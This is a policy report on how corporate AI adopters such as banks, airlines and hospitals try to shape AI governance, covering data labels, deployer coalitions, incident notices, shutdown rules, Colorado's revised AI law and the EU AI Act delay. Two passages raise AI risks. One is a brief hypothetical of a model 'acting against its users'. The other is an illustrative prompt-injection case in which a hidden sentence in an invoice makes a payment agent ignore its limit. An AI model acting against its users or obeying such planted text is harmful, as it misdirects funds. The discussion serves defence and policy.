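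The label works less well for a chatbot built on a frontier model. The integrator can describe the fee schedules and sample conversations it used, but it probably knows little about the model's training data. It could copy the summary of training content that the AI Act requires from makers of general-purpose models, but a summary of much of the internet won't help a bank predict whether the chatbot will quote the wrong fee. For such a chatbot, the third answer is the most useful, mainly because the integrator's terms on data may be looser than the developer's.

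A supplier fills in the label itself, so it could give the same kind of vague or flattering answers that governments received on the AI FactSheet. A bank can check some answers by testing the product, but it can't easily check where 4 million loan records came from. The bank would need a contract term making the supplier responsible for false answers, or an auditor with access to the records.

Smaller banks would probably gain most from a good label. In 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury described a growing gap between large institutions, which were developing their own AI systems, and smaller ones, which might lack the data to do so. A small bank that has to buy its AI depends much more on what suppliers choose to disclose.

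Some evidence suggests that the label is spreading. Crosman reported in September 2026 that the idea was "starting to take off" (*Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*). The finance group's paper on explaining AI outputs also relies on the labels, according to Wolf & Company's *AI Explainability*. But Wolf & Company, an advisory firm, recommends pilot projects for high-risk uses as a medium-term step, which suggests that many banks hadn't started. ABA Banking Journal notes that the label came with a video to help staff make the case for it inside their own companies, so using it probably wasn't routine yet.

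Supervisors could speed this up. Judging by its title, the Bank for International Settlements paper *In data we trust?* covers "emerging policy and supervisory approaches to AI data use", which indicates that supervisors are taking an interest in the subject. If a supervisor began asking for labels in its examinations, suppliers would have to provide them or lose the banks it supervises as customers.

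### Other standards that adopters helped to write

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies from many industries, proposed similar standards in 2023 that aren't limited to finance. The eight standards cover metadata, or information attached to a dataset, such as its source, its history, how it was produced, the legal rights to it and its permitted uses. Supporters quoted in the group's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) include the heads of Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the health insurer Humana. Mastercard is also a member.

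The Alliance's approach starts earlier in the supply chain than the banks' label. In IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality of AI*, a Mastercard executive said that a dataset should carry this information from the moment it "enters the ecosystem". If a company collects text with a web scraper and sells it to an AI supplier, the scraper should appear as the source, and each later owner should pass the record on. A supplier could then fill in a bank's label from existing records. But if one company discards the record, later owners may not receive it, and much of the data in existing models has no such record.

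The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024) records that Jon Iwata, representing the Alliance, presented its standards to a federal advisory committee. CMS Critic, a site about publishing software, reports that the Alliance presented the standards as benchmarks rather than policy and set out to improve them with feedback. IBM tested them on its own data and reported faster approval of datasets. This is evidence that the standards can be useful, but not that adopters have made their suppliers comply, because IBM sells AI and trains its own models.

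Banks have also worked on an AI governance framework at the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), where staff from banks and technology suppliers write shared documents and software in public. The framework lists risks, such as leaks of confidential data and invented answers, with safeguards for each. Banks carry out most of the safeguards themselves, but they need a supplier's help with version pinning, which means staying on a fixed version of a model until they have tested the next one.

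Version pinning would help with the drift in behaviour that Facchini found, but only if the developer offers fixed versions and keeps them running long enough. A bank that needs four months to approve a new model can't follow the framework if the developer retires the old one with two months' notice. The bank could cite the framework to justify asking for a longer notice period in its contract. Anyone can copy the framework without telling FINOS, so it is hard to know how many banks have done so.

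In health care, hospitals and universities set up the Coalition for Health AI with technology companies, including Microsoft and Google. It has published a model card, a short form on which the maker of a medical AI tool states its intended use, the data behind it, its test results and its known limitations. If a tool for spotting sepsis was trained mostly on data from adults, a children's hospital could see from the card that it needs more evidence before using the tool. The card covers more than the banks' data label because a hospital also needs to know how well the tool performed.

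There is little evidence of the card's use. A work group at the Minnesota Department of Health (2026) set aside 25 minutes for the coalition at a January meeting, which at least indicates that state officials are paying attention. A federal rule already required makers of certified health-record software to give users similar information about some predictive tools, but in late 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement. If it does, hospitals will have to rely more on their bargaining power to get the cards filled in.

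### Rules for use, or rules for frontier models?

Adopters seem to have shaped mainly the rules for how organisations choose and use AI. In the finance framework controls that Braswell lists, for example, "the organization" that has to act is the financial institution. The framework has the bank set up a process for evaluating suppliers, but none of the ten controls would require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Braswell picked these controls as relevant to lawyers, so they aren't a fair sample of all 230, but they do fit the project's stated purpose. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector* says the documents support "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI", and the department's earlier announcement stresses practical implementation over prescriptive requirements.

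Formal standards committees give corporate adopters little influence over frontier AI developers. The EU asked for standards on high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, but used a separate code of practice for general-purpose models. A bank that wins an argument in JTC 21, the European committee writing those standards, could therefore improve the rules for a hiring tool without affecting how a frontier developer tests its next model. Frontier developers also have their own plans for common standards.

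Data is a partial exception, because the banks' label and the Alliance's metadata both cover what went into a model, and therefore how the developer built it. A frontier developer that had to keep such records for every dataset would need to change how it collects data. But the buyers are only requesting information, and their concerns are privacy, copyright and accuracy. A developer could complete the whole label and still release a model with dangerous abilities.

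This could change if adopters used the same methods to seek a different kind of evidence. Banks could ask NIST to include the results of a developer's tests for dangerous abilities in any evidence it recommends, which would give suppliers a reason to get those results from the developer. But banks would first have to want them, and so far they have mostly asked for evidence about their own data and customers.

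## What have coalitions of corporate adopters asked for?

On November 19, 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines formed America's AI Deployer Council to lobby for businesses that use AI. According to Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*, the members complain in an open letter that policymakers have "left out" large companies that use AI when discussing how to govern it. Mills adds that Washington has mainly included frontier developers and other technology companies in these discussions.

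The council is a better guide to what buyers want than most industry groups, because none of its members trains frontier models or sells computing power. General Motors and John Deere do build AI into the vehicles they sell, so they also answer to their own customers. The members are enthusiastic about AI and hope to persuade a sceptical public of its benefits. The council's adviser, John Bailey, described that as a job for deployers and developers together.

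Bailey complained to Mills that developers don't have to tell the businesses using their models about safety incidents, and that a model could suddenly become unavailable after an incident. Mills's article contains no draft rule for either problem, so the rules and most of the costs below are illustrations.

### Telling customers about incidents

Bailey first complains that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to their business customers, who still have to manage the risk. In the United States, the duty to report comes mostly from state law. The law firm Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) mentions frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The incident clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms cover only personal data, so they don't require the companies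 to tell customers about other kinds of incidents.

Suppose an airline uses an AI model in an agent that pays suppliers, and the model's developer discovers that a sentence hidden in an invoice can make the model ignore a payment limit. If the developer tells only a regulator, the agent may go on paying fake invoices for weeks. Telling the airline too would let it switch off automatic payments that day and check the invoices it has already paid. The notice would have to list the affected model versions and the steps customers should take. It should probably leave out the hidden sentence, since a recipient might misuse it.

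Congress could require AI developers to tell affected customers about an incident within, say, 72 hours of telling the government. It could add this duty to either of two House proposals that already require incident reports. One is Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June. Developers would have to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and licensed outside auditors would look for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The other would require reports of serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

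How useful such a rule would be to buyers would depend mostly on what counts as an incident. The audits in Obernolte's draft are about catastrophic risk. If customer notices had the same scope, the airline might hear about the theft of a model but not about the invoice trick, which it most needs to know about. The other bill seems a better fit because it covers a wider range of failures.

Sending the notices would cost developers little. If one in ten of Anthropic's roughly 1,900 customers with million-dollar accounts wanted a two-hour call with an engineer whose time costs $300 an hour, the calls would cost about $114,000. Lost sales could cost far more. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so if a notice led customers to spend 1% less for one month, the company would lose about $56 million in revenue.

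That loss would give a developer a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to hide them. The penalty in Obernolte's draft is $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner, and a developer that expected to lose $56 million might prefer to pay it. The penalty could reach $1.9 billion if the developer failed to tell 1,900 customers and each counted as a separate violation. Even a large penalty wouldn't stop a developer from looking less hard for incidents, so a notice rule would work better if outside auditors looked for them too.

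### When a model is switched off

Bailey's second complaint concerns what he called a "kill switch". Developers are under pressure to show the U.S. government new models before release, and officials can weigh the risks. But a serious problem might emerge only after businesses have built a model into critical systems, when shutting it down abruptly could create new dangers.

A company can also lose access to a model for reasons other than a safety incident. In March 2026, four technology trade groups asked the Trump administration to reconsider labelling a major American AI company a "supply chain risk". TechNet, one of the four, said the label had sent "a ripple of uncertainty" through the industry. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, applied the label, so it matters most to companies with military contracts, such as GE Aerospace, which makes engines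 for military aircraft.

A rule on shutdowns could require a developer to try less disruptive measures first. Suppose an airline uses a model to rebook passengers, and the developer learns during a winter storm that the model gives criminals detailed help with cyberattacks. The developer would first try to block that kind of help for everyone. If that failed, it would move customers to the previous version of the model, and shut down the service only if that version was dangerous too. A developer that only wanted to retire an old model would have to give several months' notice.

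The developer would have to keep the previous version ready to run. If that took 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost about $35 million a year. Anthropic could afford this, but a developer that is short of computing power would also give up whatever it could have earned by using those chips for other customers.

Delay could do much more harm to people who aren't party to the sale, because criminals may still be using the model while the developer works through the steps. The developer could reduce this problem by cutting off everyone except businesses whose identity it had checked, which would keep the airline running and shut out most attackers. That wouldn't help if the model itself had started to act against its users, because the airline's own agents would then be part of the danger. The rule would need an exception for such emergencies. It would also have to bind government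 officials, who could otherwise still order the sudden shutdown that the developer had promised to avoid.

Buyers can partly protect themselves by keeping a second developer's model tested and ready. This means doing much of the approval work twice, which is probably why they would rather have the developer provide the backup.

### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

JPMorgan Chase also helped start a much larger coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI), which is mainly concerned with attacks on its members. Nine companies, including AT&T, Mastercard and the electricity company Southern Company, launched it in February 2026. ACI describes itself as the successor to the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group, in which energy, finance and telecommunications companies had worked together for more than a decade.

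The founders were reacting more to government cutbacks than to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May that the Trump administration had made deep cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend essential services. The administration had also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework that let companies and officials meet privately without antitrust concerns. The ACI planned to study how sectors depend on each other, prepare for several emergencies at once, help the government counter attackers, and advise policymakers on laws and regulation.

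AI became much more important to the group that summer. From July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the heads of major banks and technology companies to invite them to join. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Reuters report that his calls had drawn more than 40 companies by early August. The trading platform Webull, summarizing the same report, says only that Dimon and the ACI had contacted more than 40 companies and had disclosed no results. Recent cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had added to the urgency.

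On September 29, the day several developers signed the White House accord, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it had nearly fifty members across six sectors, with Dimon as chair. Its aims include understanding the cyber risks that language models create, fixing the weaknesses they reveal, making open-source code safer and recovering faster from attacks. It also wants to promote the secure adoption of language models and stay in close contact with the administration and Congress.

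None of these aims requires anything specific of a frontier developer, such as test results, notice of incidents or a slower release. But Dimon himself has long stressed that access to the most advanced models must be strictly controlled, according to 中财网's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙牵头组建AI风险跨行业联盟* (2026), a Chinese news summary. That would place a real demand on developers by limiting who could buy their best products.

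The ACI's members have an unusually strong private reason to care about cyberattacks, one kind of wide-scale risk. If criminals use a model to attack banks or power grids, these members are the targets, and they would pay for the repairs and lose business even if they had never bought that model. The externality objection is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than for most other misuse, although a power company will still care more about attacks on its own network than about attacks on a hospital's.

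### Sellers in the buyers' coalition

The ACI's members include Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't among its information technology members. Including large technology companies makes sense for the group's security work. If attackers find a flaw in a cloud platform that hundreds of banks and utilities use, the cloud company has to fix it, so an emergency plan would be much less useful without that company.

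The seven technology companies in the ACI make it a poor guide to what buyers want from AI policy. If it proposed that developers must tell customers about incidents, Google and Microsoft would have to support a new duty for themselves. The technology companies are only about a seventh of the membership, but industry groups tend to avoid positions that important members strongly oppose. The ACI will probably find it easier to agree on safer open-source code, which helps everyone, than on rules that shift costs from buyers to developers. Promoting the adoption of language models also benefits the members that sell them.

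JPMorgan Chase and FedEx belong to both the ACI and the Deployer Council, which began seven weeks after the ACI's expansion. The two companies may have wanted a group that could disagree with developers in public, though neither has given that reason.

### The companies in between

Integrators have their own coalition, with interests that differ from those of developers and buyers. In October 2024, six companies, including Salesforce, Box and Twilio, wrote to the leaders of a House task force on AI (Peraton, *House AI Integrators Letter*, 2024). They complained that lawmakers were dividing the industry into "developers" and "deployers", when many companies retrain, modify or combine other companies' models and sell the result. They wanted legal duties to match each company's role.

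Eight companies launched the AI Integrators Council (2025) the following June to press the same point. Most sell business software, while Peraton and SAIC work mainly for government agencies. Axios (2025) reported that the companies wanted to talk to lawmakers about how people use AI in their products every day. *8 Companies Launch AI Integrators Council to Guide AI Policy*, by Roberts, reports that the council also wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, asking the government to recognise integrators as a separate part of the supply chain.

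The category matters for rules on incident notices, for example. If the law required developers to notify deployers, a bank that bought its chatbot from a software firm might never get the notice unless that firm was also required to pass it on. If each company has 72 hours to pass on the notice, the bank could hear six days after the developer told the government. A better rule would set one deadline for the whole chain.

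Integrators and buyers are likely to disagree about who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot for a bank by retraining a model on the bank's old customer conversations, and the chatbot begins to reveal details from them. The model's original developer will blame the retraining. The bank will want the software firm to cover its losses, because its contract is with that firm. If the law treats the software firm as a developer, the firm may also have to test for dangers in a model whose original training it knows little about.

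The integrators are right that two categories don't describe this supply chain well, but their letters also serve their own interests, since a new category could come with lighter duties. Their position would be easier to judge if they named the duties they would accept. In the 2024 letter, they offered to supply specific proposals and legislative language but didn't include any.

### Joint tests and early access to Mythos

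Separately from the ACI, a group of banks is testing frontier models for security vulnerabilities. Almazora mentions it only briefly, and the banks have published little about it. Joint testing could save them money. For example, if ten banks each spent $400,000 to test the same model, they would pay $4 million for ten similar reports, whereas one thorough joint test might cost $1 million. They could also give the developer a single list of faults, which would be harder to ignore than one bank's complaint.

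Banks that test models together would usually be much safer under antitrust law sharing their results than agreeing not to buy from a developer until it fixes the faults. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that industry alliances without federal oversight lack the antitrust immunity that once protected this kind of work. He was talking about the ACI, but the banks could have the same problem.

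Individual companies have had a different kind of access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included JPMorgan Chase and technology companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

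Early users of a model that can find software flaws have good reasons to want a say in when others get it. For example, a bank that used the model to find 600 flaws in its own software and could fix 50 a week would need twelve weeks to fix them all. If the developer released the model to everyone after six weeks, attackers could use it to look for the 300 flaws that remained. The bank would want the developer to wait, but the developer would lose sales each week it waited.

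No public evidence shows that the early users of Mythos had a formal say in its release. Anthropic picked them and set the conditions. They could tell Anthropic how many flaws they were finding and how long repairs took, and it may well have taken this into account. But a company that complained too loudly might worry about losing access to the next model. Early users also gain an advantage over competitors while access stays limited, so their advice to delay a wider release would be partly self-interested.

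Dimon has criticized Anthropic's model despite his bank's early access to it. In July, he said of the risks, "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos," as Almazora reports. In November, he compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The complaint is partly about money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026) notes that a model that helps defend a bank's systems may also expose weaknesses that the bank must then pay to fix.

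An executive order in June directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws and the distribution of repairs (*AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026). But a bank that reports its own flaws creates a record of them. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that sharing vulnerabilities with the government's Gold Eagle hub could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Banks may therefore withhold reports of their most serious flaws unless the law protects them when they share.

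The same order created a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government on their most powerful models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks could come to treat the resulting tests as a seal of inspection. That would give developers a commercial reason to take part without any coalition having to negotiate for it. But Mintz notes that the order uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the framework covers, so a bank might struggle to tell what a model's inclusion meant.

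### Requests, promises and results

The coalitions have obtained much less than they have asked for, at least in public.

| Group | Asked for | Promised | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's AI Deployer Council | A bigger say in AI policy; its adviser also raised incident notice and sudden shutdowns | No public promise | No known change in policy |
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | A replacement for the abolished council where companies and officials could meet; a role in policy on infrastructure security | By May 2026, the Department of Homeland Security was developing a replacement | Joint work with CISA on plans for responding to cyber incidents |
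| AI Integrators Council | Formal recognition of integrators, with duties that match their role | No public promise | No known change in federal law |
| Early users of Mythos | No public joint demand | Early use of the model | Time to find and repair flaws before wider access |

The Deployer Council's empty record means little, because the group was only a few weeks old at the start of December. The integrators' lack of visible results means more because they have had since 2024, though Congress has been slow to pass any broad AI law. The ACI's progress was modest too. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government wasn't answering infrastructure companies' questions about the replacement council.

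The ACI's predecessor is the best reason to think that such groups can influence policy. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its leaders helped shape cybersecurity laws and executive policy, including the influential recommendations of a commission that Congress set up. But that group worked on a problem where companies and the government largely wanted the same thing. The Deployer Council would ask Congress to put new duties on frontier developers, which have their own lobbyists and much closer ties to the officials who write AI policy.

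## Have adopters changed laws and regulators' plans?

Colorado has passed a rule close to what the Deployer Council's adviser wants. From January 1, 2027, a company that sells AI for decisions about people's jobs, loans or homes must tell its business customers about important updates. The rule is part of Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, to replace a broader 2024 law that never took effect. Adopters and developers both wanted to change the 2024 law, but they disagreed about who should pay when an AI system discriminates.

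### Colorado's first law

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) covered AI that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two laws, explains that deployers could show reasonable care with a risk-management programme based on NIST's framework. Deployers also had to assess each system's likely effects, tell people when the system was used and let them challenge the result.

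For example, an employer that used AI to rank job applicants would have had to write an impact assessment, notify the applicants, and give those it rejected an explanation and a chance to appeal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that each violation carried a fine of up to $20,000. An employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could have owed up to $10 million if each failure counted as a separate violation.

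Polis signed the law with "reservations", and a month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsors promised to revise it. Adopters had several complaints, including a warning from some companies and educational institutions that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff's time, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

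The first serious attempt to loosen Colorado's AI regulations failed in May 2025. TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports that the Colorado Bankers Association and the trade group TechNet objected that the bill didn't exempt AI systems that detect fraud. A lobbyist for the state's main union federation complained that labour groups had given business 90% of what it wanted. The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, eventually asked a committee to reject it.

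IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a lawyer, David Stauss, who thought the bill failed partly because developers and deployers couldn't agree on who should be responsible for how a model is used. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser sided with deployers on one part of this question, arguing that developers should do impact assessments because many organisations that adopt AI are unprepared to do them. He also wanted to exempt small start-ups and delay the whole law by a year.

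### The fight over shared liability

Polis called a special session in August 2025, and Rodriguez tried again with a bill that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. This could have greatly changed who paid.

Suppose a court awards $1 million to job applicants whom a screening tool unfairly rejected, and finds the tool's maker 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If each company pays according to its fault, the maker owes $700,000 and the employer $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicants can collect the full $1 million from either company, which then has to recover the other's share.

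A large developer would have good reason to fear joint liability, because it has many customers and plenty of money for claimants to pursue. The employer might like the rule if its supplier were Google. But if the supplier were a start-up that went bankrupt, the employer could have to pay the start-up's $700,000 as well as its own share. Whether adopters wanted joint liability would therefore depend partly on who sold them their AI.

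Leading Democrats thought they had a deal on the Sunday night of the session, but by Monday it had fallen apart. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, telling the Senate that business, consumer advocates, unions and educators had agreed, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", The Colorado Sun reported.

That account probably overstates how united businesses were. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called joint liability "harmful" and urged lawmakers to vote against it. The Chamber represents many kinds of businesses, so its opposition doesn't prove that adopters agreed with developers, but it does make it unlikely that only technology companies objected. *Colorado’s AI Act* (Simon, 2025) adds that Rodriguez had made the liability clause harsher during the Senate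 debate by removing some protections from it. Rodriguez then withdrew the clause, but it was too late to save the deal.

Adopters were well represented among the lobbyists. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, and Simon notes that major health-care companies were among those hiring more than one. At the time, they only got the 2024 law delayed from February to June 30, 2026. The delay gave the law's opponents another legislative session, which they used to get it replaced. Simon, who supported the law, had taken the limited result as a sign of how hard it would be to undo.

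### The governor's working group

In October 2025, Polis appointed an 18-member group to find a compromise. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that he did so on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation. According to MeriTalk, the group included representatives of hospitals, school districts and other technology users, as well as consumer groups and technology companies. Its meetings weren't fully public, so it is hard to trace each clause to the people who wanted it.

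The group announced a unanimous proposal on March 17, 2026. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said the members had attached many caveats to their votes (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The proposal replaced joint liability with a rule that divides fault between developer and deployer. Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber and sat on the group, was particularly pleased with that change and with the decision not to let people sue under the new law.

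Rodriguez turned the proposal into SB 26-189 with few changes. The main one limited the "right to cure", which lets a company fix a violation before the attorney general takes it to court. He cut the cure period from 90 days to 60 and made the right expire in 2030.

None of the witnesses listed for the May 5 Senate hearing on Colorado's SB26-189 opposed the bill outright. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records support from the Colorado Hospital Association, the Colorado Technology Association, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and a teachers' union. The Colorado Chamber wanted amendments, as did Consumer Reports and several labour groups, who presumably wanted different changes from the Chamber. No bank association is listed as a speaker.

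### What changed between the two laws

| Subject | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Deployers must assess each covered system's likely effects | No requirement |
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No specific duty, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Information owed to deployers | Documents on intended uses, testing, data governance and risks | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions, plus notice of important updates |
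| Division of fault | No rule for dividing it | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer in suits under state discrimination law |
| Shifting liability by contract | No ban | A clause is void if it protects a company from paying for its own unlawful discrimination |

The duty to give notice of updates could be the most useful gain for adopters. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms include such a duty. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a material update to include any change to a model or its default settings that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to affect the results in a way that matters for the product's intended use. If an update made a hiring tool more likely to favour graduates of elite universities, as some language models did in Facchini's tests of start-up founders, the employer should hear about it "within a reasonable time".

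Deployers also lost some rights to information. The 2024 law would have required developers to give them documents about testing, and to warn known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination. The new law requires developers to disclose known risks and report changes to a product's limitations, but it doesn't require them to test for problems.

The duty to inform deployers is also narrow, applying only if the developer marketed, configured or contracted for the product to be used in consequential decisions. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer questions about fees isn't entitled to the information. The law also exempts general-purpose chatbots if the seller doesn't promote them for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

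A frontier developer can therefore avoid most of these duties. Suppose an integrator builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and sells it to an airline. The integrator must tell the airline about important updates. The frontier developer counts as a developer under the law only if it designed or marketed its model for use in such a tool, or contracted for that use. Otherwise, the law doesn't require it to tell the integrator when the model changes, and the integrator may find out too late to give the airline much warning.

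The ban on shifting liability helps whichever company has less bargaining power, which will often be the buyer. In the earlier example, the toolmaker couldn't use its contract to make the employer pay the toolmaker's $700,000 share, nor could the employer pass on its own $300,000 share, though both could still buy insurance.

It's less clear whether a court would enforce a clause that caps the toolmaker's liability at a year's fees. The court might strike down the cap because the law voids clauses that have "the effect" of protecting a company from these damages, or uphold it because the law leaves other commercial contract terms alone.

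The law's liability section doesn't itself create joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so in some cases a claimant may still be able to collect the whole sum from one company. Goodwin's summary that the law "rules out" such liability goes a little too far.

### Which side got its way?

Adopters got rid of the requirements that would have created the most work for them, the impact assessments and the risk-management programme. They also narrowed the right to appeal. A person turned down for a job can ask a human to reconsider the decision, but the employer has to agree only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Fraud detection, which the bankers had raised in May 2025, is now exempt.

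Hospitals did especially well. Most of the law doesn't apply to health-care providers operating from within Colorado, except when they make decisions about employment or financial assistance. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology. The Colorado Hospital Association had argued that its industry was already highly regulated. It also wanted extra safeguards when no Colorado-based provider oversees an AI tool, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The final text treats out-of-state providers more strictly.

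The 2024 law conditionally exempted many banks because federal agencies already supervised them, but its replacement drops this exemption, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A bank can still satisfy some of the disclosure rules with the notices that federal law requires when it refuses credit. The new rules are clearly lighter for an employer that neither law exempts, but they may be heavier for a bank that would have been exempt under the 2024 law.

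Developers avoided joint liability and won a rule that they aren't liable when a customer uses a product in a way the developer didn't intend, market or agree to. Developers and deployers no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general.

The two groups wanted the same thing on many other points, so the result shows little about which had more influence. Both benefit from the new law's right to cure and its ban on private suits. Bryan Leach, who runs the shopping app Ibotta, told KUNC that deployers should have a chance to fix violations they might not know about (*Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology works*, 2026). Adam Burrows, a venture capital investor, made much the same argument for future start-ups.

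Weiser's proposal to move impact assessments from deployers to developers would have been a better test of adopters' influence over developers. It would have relieved adopters of a burden and given them something useful from their suppliers. But neither group has to do the assessments now. The adopters' clearest victory reduced developers' obligations as well as their own.

### What the lawsuit contributed

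On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it was too vague and violated free speech, among other claims. The U.S. Department of Justice joined the case on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

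The lawsuit can't explain most of what is in SB 26-189, because the working group had published its proposal more than three weeks before the suit. The lawsuit may have made legislators more eager to pass the bill quickly. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reports that the sponsors expected the repeal to make the case moot. Rodriguez also described the bill as a response to the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation and to the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. The administration's pressure began before the lawsuit, with an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, so it could have influenced the working group too.

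The lawsuit has had a clearer effect on enforcement. A court order of April 27, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), covers both the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same session. Under the order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request an injunction. The attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

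If Colorado finished its rules on December 31, for example, xAI could wait until January 28 to file, and the judge might take months to decide. Meanwhile, the law would formally be in force, but the attorney general couldn't punish anyone for breaking it. The state doesn't seem to expect much enforcement work anyway. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that it would need less than half of one extra employee.

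### Europe's two-year pause

European adopters publicly asked for a delay to the AI Act. On July 3, 2025, the chief executives of more than forty companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, signed a request for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to "stop the clock" on the act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European industry to use AI as well as to develop it.

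A Commission spokesman rejected the idea the next day. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The final amendment to the AI Act has been in force since July 27, 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after a two-year pause | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
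| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2028 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2029 | August 2, 2028 |

The companies got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for uses such as hiring, and 12 months for regulated products. They got no delay for general-purpose models. The Act already gave developers of those models a year before the Commission could fine them, and the Omnibus didn't extend that period.

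Adopters, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, have more time to prepare, while the developers that trained the underlying models had to comply on schedule. But the letter didn't come only from adopters. Mistral, a French company that trains general-purpose models, also signed it, and General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral, led the initiative behind it.

The adopters might not have gained if the Commission had agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part of their request that failed. Those rules require developers to give technical information to companies that build products on their models. An airline or a bank building its own tools could use that information, as could its integrators. Postponing the rules would have delayed access to information that the adopters' suppliers don't promise in their standard contracts.

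Late standards explain the Commission's choices better than the letter does. The Commission delayed the rules for high-risk systems after the committee writing the standards for them missed its 2025 deadline. It kept the rules for general-purpose models, which companies could already follow using a code of practice that came out a week after the letter and that Mistral signed.

The timing fits this explanation too. A month before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, had said she wouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready. In June, a trade group for large technology companies and Sweden's prime minister had both asked for a pause. The U.S. government was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules.

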